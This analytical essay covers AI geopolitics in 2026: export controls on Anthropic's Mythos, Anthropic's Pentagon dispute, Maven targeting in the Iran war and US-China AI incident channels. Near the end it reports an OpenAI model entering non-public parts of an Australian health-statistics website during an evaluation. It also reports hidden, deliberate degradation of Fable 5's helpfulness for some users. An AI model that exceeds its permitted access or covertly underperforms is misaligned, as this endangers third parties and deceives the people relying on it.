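European governments began asking for Mythos before the June order. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, Anthropic at first let only a few countries, including Britain, evaluate the model, and EU institutions openly demanded access. The Europeans were responding to Anthropic's choice in April. They also had some confidence in the supplier, since they wanted to use an American model on their own sensitive systems.

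The order raised the question of whether such access would last. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that it showed the danger of relying on American models. His is the foreign reaction most clearly linked to the order, because he cited the order as his reason. He was describing a commitment problem. Washington wants its allies to build on American AI, but it can cut them off once they have, as it did in June, in one evening and without consulting them. Chinese companies deciding whether to buy Nvidia's chips had faced the same risk.

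Allies could also infer something from the order about how Washington saw them. American officials were mainly worried about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order treated a Canadian hospital the same way as a Russian spy. The partial permission granted two weeks later covered only American organisations.

NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Officials expected the closing statement to mention AI only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of cyber policy at NATO, said that allies avoid formal talks on subjects where they lack consensus, and predicted that they would talk privately instead. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, planned to attend partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, did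 not plan to send anyone.

This is good evidence that allies were frustrated, but not that they changed their policies. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* gives one example of Europe building its own capability, an alliance between the French AI company Mistral and the German defence company Helsing, but they announced it in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos. The order gave Europeans a new argument for a policy that some of them already favoured.

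### China's response

Chinese companies had little access to lose, because Anthropic had refused since September 2025 to serve companies under Chinese control. Chinese officials were reacting mainly to what the model could do and to Americans having it.

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials in Beijing privately feared in August that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a similar point publicly in an official journal. He cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a sign that AI was making it much more efficient to find vulnerabilities and develop malicious software. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, but *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) points out that he gave no example of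 an attack. Chen's article can be linked to the models because he names them, but it can't be linked to the export order.

Project Glasswing was a defensive programme, but Beijing had reasons to see it as a threat. Many Chinese organisations run the same operating systems and browsers as American ones, so they benefit from each fix, but until the fix arrives an American company knows how to break into their machines. American agencies, including the NSA, were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. Anthropic also promised to take part in a US government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and in its April announcement it called for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". This is the security dilemma that Herz described, made harder because defenders and attackers start with the same list of flaws.

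Americans have a similar suspicion of China. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that state hackers were using the reports.

In early July, a few weeks after the American order, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's best models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials were also considering using national security law against people who steal or leak AI technology. China was already guarding its AI industry before the American order. It began investigating Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus in January and blocked it in April. So although the timing suggests imitation, the order can at most have given China a precedent or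 a reason to hurry.

The Chinese company 360 Security Technology unveiled two models in late June as counterparts to Mythos. The comparison ties its announcement to Anthropic's model but may have been marketing. Two weeks is very little time to build such models, so work on them probably began before the order.

### Copying and hidden limits

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Anyone with a customer account can try it, so a company that sells access to a model also lets its rivals try to copy it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude.

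In June 2026, by contrast, users were suspicious of the supplier. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks, that it would secretly make the model less helpful to people developing frontier models by altering their prompts or adjusting the model itself. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

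Ferren describes the targets as people suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology, which is easy to confuse with distillation. Under the original policy, the hidden limits were for work such as building training systems or designing AI chips. Users whom Anthropic caught distilling the model would have seen that it had limited them.

According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. A notice that helps honest researchers understand why an answer is poor can also alert dishonest ones to try different wording.

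When limits are secret, users have reason to suspect every poor answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable answers one in twenty hard technical questions badly without any limit, and always answers badly when Anthropic limits it. If the limits affect 0.03% of questions, the chance that a typical user's bad answer was limited is only 0.6%. For a researcher who triggers the limits with half of their questions, the chance is 95%. But users could not know which group they were in, and they had only Anthropic's word for the 0.03%.

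Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said users would now see whenever Fable handed a request to Opus 4.8, but it kept the limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two of Anthropic's reasons. The company's terms forbid customers to build competing models, and it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. The system card gives a third reason, that Fable might speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards. A company protecting only its profits would have wanted the same limits, so the safety reason is hard to test.

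Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI development, but everyone else could. This would be a costly signal, because a company that mainly wanted to stay ahead would lose the most from it. But outsiders could not easily check how Anthropic used its own model, and a less careful rival could use Fable to overtake it.

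Making the limits visible repairs much of the damage, because honest users can then switch to another tool, but it does not prove that no hidden limits remain. Anthropic's customers had better grounds for suspicion than China had over Nvidia's chips, because Anthropic itself had described the hidden limits. This disclosure counts in its favour, though few customers read a document that long.

### Open release, selective release or withholding?

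"Open release" can mean offering a model to everyone through the developer's own service, as Anthropic does with Fable. The developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It can also mean publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. The table compares publishing the weights of a model like Mythos with the two main alternatives.

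| | Defenders | Attackers | Allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing the weights** | All can use it at once | Can use it without safeguards | Nobody can cut them off | Can use it and build on it |
| **Selective release** | Chosen ones get a head start | Must steal access or wait | Depend on the developer and its government | Have no access and may fear an attack |
| **Withholding** | Gain nothing | Gain nothing | Gain nothing | Cannot tell whether someone is using it secretly |

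Ferren makes a strong case for wide access, though not for publishing weights. He wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some malicious people get them too. He argues that open-source software and rewards for reporting bugs have made systems safer, although they also expose flaws. Published weights would remove allies' fear of another 12 June.

The best reply is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs one working exploit, whereas defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get every user to install it. In April they had hardly started. Attackers can also learn from fixes where the flaws were. Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), so anyone slow to update is in more danger than before. This reply gets weaker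 as rivals catch up, because restrictions then keep the tools from defenders but not from attackers.

The case for selective release depends on how much defenders can fix during their head start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that those with access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws in their software each month and that nobody else fixes any.

| Share of all flaws that are in these defenders' software | Head start | Flaws left when attackers catch up |
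|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 months | 56% |
| 60% | 12 months | 44% |
| 90% | 6 months | 34% |
| 90% | 3 months | 56% |

Here, bringing in more defenders helps more than doubling the head start. But each new user could also cause a leak, and if wider access halves the head start, the gain disappears. The speed of repair matters too, because in the first case 84% of all flaws remain after six months if defenders fix only a twentieth of theirs each month.

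The head start is probably short, since the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones and AI is quickly getting better at hacking. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

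Critics of selective release also object that a private company decides who gets protection, and that large firms are better placed to lobby for it than small hospitals or volunteer programmers. Anthropic's answer, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is to give more people the model's results without giving them the model. Customers submit code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask for an exploit. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Sharing only the results spreads the benefits with less risk, but an attacker could still submit a copy of someone else's code to learn its flaws. Anthropic therefore has to check who its customers are.

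Because almost every flaw was still unfixed in April, selective release was better than publishing the weights. Its main weakness was that allies had no assurance of keeping their access. Washington could have reduced this problem by agreeing in advance on the grounds for suspending a model and how much notice allies would get.

Withholding a model from everyone avoids leaks and favouritism, and it would be the safest course if every capable developer did the same, but they probably would not. If Anthropic's forecast was right, withholding Mythos would have delayed such models by 6 to 12 months at most, and defenders would then have faced them without a head start. The June shutdown was a two-week trial of withholding. Defenders using Mythos 5 lost access to it, while attackers could still use any other model they had. A longer pause would make sense only if developers could check that their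 rivals were holding back too.

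## AI targeting in the Iran war and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Before Mythos, Anthropic was already in conflict with the US government over what the armed forces could do with its Claude models. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because the company would not drop two limits on military use. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a system that included Claude. Both events gave foreign governments evidence about whether a company's limits restrain its government and whether to count civilian AI models as military power.

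### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Google worked on it until staff protests led the company to withdraw. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, later became the main supplier. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* describes a system that combines several kinds of intelligence, then ranks and recommends targets. People make decisions at each stage.

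| Stage | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals | Where to point the sensors |
| Finding | Flags possible targets and compares them with databases | Whether a site is what the software suggests |
| Ranking | Puts possible targets in order | Which ones to put forward |
| Approval | Displays the information | Whether a strike is lawful and worth the risk to civilians |
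| Strike | Passes on the location | Whether to fire or call it off |

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Earlier reports, which The Decoder repeats, said that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone proposes attacking it.

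American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an army corps using Maven in exercises could do the work with about 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked 12 hours and divided 1,000 targets among themselves, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. Planners prepare many first-day targets long in advance, so most of that time would go to checking that existing entries are still correct.

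Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 1,000 sites have become civilian since they were last checked. Reviewers who catch nine in ten such errors would miss one, and hurried reviewers who catch half would miss five. Reviewers who only compare the recommendation with the database it came from would miss all ten, however long they took. Rushing therefore does the most harm when it leaves no time to look for fresh evidence.

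### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with an American official and a person familiar with the targeting. More than 100 children died, but the exact number is uncertain. The *Los Angeles Times* estimated that 120 children died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

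Press reports, mostly citing unnamed officials, allege several failures. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems were not connected. CNN's sources said senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators also blamed staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

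Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Developments Today, a less established outlet, writes that investigators blamed an outdated database, not Maven's algorithms. Both reports could be true, because if the database still listed the school as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, software working as designed would have recommended it.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role Claude had played, if any, which is plausible because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says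 He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A human decision would have protected the school only if the person had better information than the software.

As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, which would show what Maven recommended, who checked it and what they saw. In April, investigators sent the findings to Central Command, which ran the war. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. By early July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published anything, the Associated Press (2026) found. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

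This silence makes it hard for other governments to tell whether the strike was a mistake or the United States was willing to accept such deaths. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A full account could reduce some of the suspicion, but it would also reveal how the United States chooses its targets. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies to explaining an error as well as to inspecting weapons.

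### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", broadly meaning the use of AI to kill without a person making the decision.

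In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two of them. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, although the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

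The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If each supplier set its own limits, officers would also have to know which model they were using before they knew what they could do with it.

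Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI makes possible. For instance, American agencies can already buy people's location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn such data into detailed records of millions of people. A promise to obey the law also limits autonomous weapons only loosely, because American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons.

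As models improve, Amodei's argument about reliability will weaken, but the surveillance problem will get worse. The Pentagon has a good case for refusing to buy a product with limits it dislikes, but a much weaker case for punishing Anthropic, because the company had offered to help it move to another supplier.

Other suppliers were willing to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the same two concerns, but it also allowed all lawful uses. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo. By June the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful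 use" clause, so any company seeking a new contract would have had to accept one.

### Two courts, two answers

Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. An hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal supply-chain designation followed on 3 March under two different laws. Michael had just described Anthropic as "hostile" in the risk assessment behind the designation. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

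Michael warned in his assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, but then argued that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted update instead. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, but said the difference was that it could not trust Anthropic.

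China had raised similar doubts about Nvidia's chips, which a foreign buyer also cannot fully inspect. But Anthropic's conduct was poor evidence that it would sabotage a system. A company planning to interfere secretly would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic instead refused openly and risked billions of dollars in revenue, a costly signal that it took the limits seriously. The Pentagon had better grounds to worry that Anthropic might train later versions of Claude to refuse some lawful tasks.

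Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be a risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
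| **Anthropic's motives** | No credible evidence that it would sabotage Claude | Irrelevant, and the court did not doubt that they were good |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Sets aside the designation and blocks the wider measures | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to because the appeals court ruled under a broader law. It said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower one. It accepted that Anthropic could not access models already in use, but pointed out that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic trains. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the broader law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic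 would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). In mid-November, the case was still open and the second designation was in force (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

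Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. Yet the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model, in April. Officials probably would not have wanted that model if they had regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

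### What can other states infer?

A foreign government would be unwise to rely on a company's limits to restrain Washington. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and the company could neither enforce them through the software nor see a breach. When it held to them, the Pentagon went to other suppliers. The Maven programme had likewise continued after Google left. If four companies could each supply a suitable model and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance of all four refusing would be only one in sixteen, and punishing the first to refuse makes the others less likely to follow.

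Anthropic's limits would have done little to reassure foreigners even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and Anthropic permitted offensive hacking. The limit on autonomous weapons mattered more abroad, but it still let the military use Claude to help choose targets as long as people approved the strikes. A foreign government would learn more from Washington's own commitments, such as a pledge to keep people involved in military decisions.

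The dispute is also evidence that American companies are independent of their government. Anthropic defied the Pentagon in public, a judge ruled for it, and it kept selling to other customers. A Chinese analyst who assumed that every American AI company follows orders would have trouble explaining this. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might try to take technology that a company refuses to sell. A rival planning for a war would care more about whether Washington could get a capability than about whether the company that made it had objected.

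Some Chinese military researchers had connected private AI with American power years before the Iran war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a 2025 study by Xiao of Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The study found that the researchers viewed private firms' abilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Their leaders may not have shared this view. Still, a model inside a targeting system gives the researchers much firmer grounds for it than a program that played Go.

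Patell and Guest point out that rivals may act on the belief that companies and the state are closely tied, even if that belief is wrong. American officials often make the same assumption about Chinese companies, citing a 2017 law that requires the companies to assist China's intelligence services. When both governments assume this, each sees a new commercial model from the other country as an addition to that country's arsenal.

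Counting every civilian model as a weapon would still overstate the threat. Claude was useful in Maven because the military had satellites, drones, databases and secure networks to connect it to, and weapons to strike the targets it found. A country with an equally good chatbot but none of these could not have struck 1,000 targets in a day. Foreign analysts could judge the threat better by counting the connections between models and armed forces, but outsiders can see product launches far more easily than classified networks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and public announcements of these partnerships are at least a partial guide to those connections.

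### Did the war speed up other militaries?

Many armed forces were adopting AI before February 2026. China's 2019 defence white paper said war was moving towards "intelligentized" forms, meaning ones that depend on AI. Israel used AI to generate targets in Gaza from 2023, and NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. Hegseth's AI strategy came out seven weeks before the Iran war. A larger AI budget in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the war had caused a change, unless it exceeded earlier plans. The best evidence would be a revised budget or doctrine that cited the war, along with records showing that officials had planned something different.

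The argument that the war sped up adoption still rests mainly on predictions, such as the one by Kempkey and colleagues about smaller wars. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. They also suggest that wartime pressure could lead armies to deploy AI before it is safe, though they call this speculative. One of their examples is Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone skills, but most of the increase came too early for that training to explain it.

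Military planners could also draw opposite lessons from the Iran war. The number of targets struck on the first day supports buying a system like Maven, while the Minab school strike supports updating databases and keeping enough people to check them. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

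Faster targeting could also weaken crisis stability. A government that expects to lose 1,000 sites on the first day of a war has more reason to fire its missiles before they are hit, as in the earlier example of missiles in silos. It could instead hide its forces, move them often or build decoys, which would make a first strike less tempting for both sides. If it bought its own targeting system, its neighbours would fear the same kind of attack.

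## The US-China agreements on AI warnings and military decisions

An air force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day leaves its opponents little time to work out whether a strange event is an accident or the start of an attack. In 2026 the United States and China agreed on confidence-building measures that could reduce this danger, though the measures don't limit what anyone may build. The two countries promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the American side says they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions.

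### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been.

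In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment, so nobody disputes what they agreed. But it was a political statement, not a treaty, and Biden had two months left in office.

After Geneva, more than two years passed without another official AI dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) finds that the White House presented the summit as a set of practical gains, while China presented it as agreement on a doctrine. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for AI talks a few days later, in reply to a question, according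 to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The new talks began in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

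Both governments announced the results of the visit on 26 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's. The table compares the two accounts. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

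| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **September: talks** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next *by* November | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next *in* November |
| **September: warnings** | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| **September: armed forces** | Faster work on crisis communications | A memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" |
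| **November: human control** | People must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The American account of the military pledge comes from Bessent, who described it on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had already talked about human control of AI in September, so his words in Shenzhen are not evidence of a new commitment. China has not publicly contradicted Bessent, but a Chinese official could later say that Xi promised only a general principle.

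It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent had said it would involve sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account describes no specific safety mechanism. By early December, there was no clear public record that officials had met separately or that the warning channel was working. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

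### What did they actually promise?

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the military pledge in three ways in a single interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved.

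The first version covers far more than the other two. American warships carry a gun called Phalanx that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and Chinese warships carry similar guns. Neither navy is likely to give them up, because a person would often react too slowly to save the ship. A pledge covering only major actions would allow these guns, but the two governments have not said whether a cyberattack on a power grid, a swarm of small drones or an order to put nuclear forces on alert would count as major.

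"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person approves every target, approves an operation that software then carries out, or watches a screen and can press a stop button. A person probably made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, so the United States could say that the strike met this standard. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in late November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, also reported an agreement to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the governments have published no list of them.

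The warning channel has similar gaps. Public statements do not specify who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House seems to use "super intelligence" as another word for AI, but the term usually means systems far more capable than humans. A government wanting to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the model responsible was not superintelligent.

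EconoTimes also describes an incident that shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's database, Chinese investigators would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and could not easily have told whether American intelligence was behind it. Officials in Beijing already feared that Washington could use Claude Mythos as a weapon. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like intentional escalation.

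The United States and the Soviet Union made a more specific agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if the detection could create such a risk. AI accidents are harder to list in advance because a model can do harm through any computer it reaches. But the United States and China could start with a few clear cases, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control or enters the other country's government networks.

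Who receives the warning also matters. Bessent runs the Treasury, which does not normally assess AI models or direct military forces. The Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, argues that leaders who agree to talk will get "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. American officials also want to keep the arrangement limited. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

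### How a warning can help, and how it can fail

A warning is useful if a government is more likely to send it after an accident than during an attack. Suppose China detects an American AI model in one of its networks and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% before hearing from Washington. The table uses invented numbers to show how a message, or the lack of one, should change this estimate.

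| Chance of a warning after an accident | Chance of a false "it was an accident" during an attack | Estimated chance of attack after a warning | Estimated chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 13% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, a warning cuts the estimate from 30% to 13%, but silence raises it to 75% because China expects an innocent government to call. Even an innocent American government might be silent, because a company had not told it about the accident or because officials were still arguing over what to admit. An unreported accident can therefore be more dangerous with a channel that both sides believe to be reliable than with no channel. Governments that open such a channel need rules requiring their companies to report incidents quickly.

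In the last row, an attacker sends a reassuring message as often as an innocent government does, so the message carries no information. The receiving government can guard against this by asking for something it can check, such as the addresses of the computers involved or a way to shut the model down. Providing this could expose the sender's secrets, so the transparency-security trade-off applies to warnings too.

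If companies report every odd result, the officials on duty will get used to false alarms and may miss the alert that matters. But warnings may come too late if governments send only the gravest ones. A rival can also learn something from each alert about what the sender's models can do.

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders took hours to send, decode and translate, and both governments sometimes broadcast them on the radio to save time. The next year the two countries opened a direct line. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, since written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding.

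Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages on the hotline during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours in June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Johnson told Kosygin that they were going only to investigate. According to The Watch, an American military journal, Washington also used the line that year to explain fleet movements that Moscow could have seen as hostile. This is good evidence that leaders used the hotline for its intended purpose, though nobody can know what Moscow would have done without the messages. Kosygin also used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American ships closer to the Syrian coast.

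A hotline is of little use if the recipient does not believe the messages. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter sent a protest over the hotline. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government, and Carter said publicly that Brezhnev was not telling the truth.

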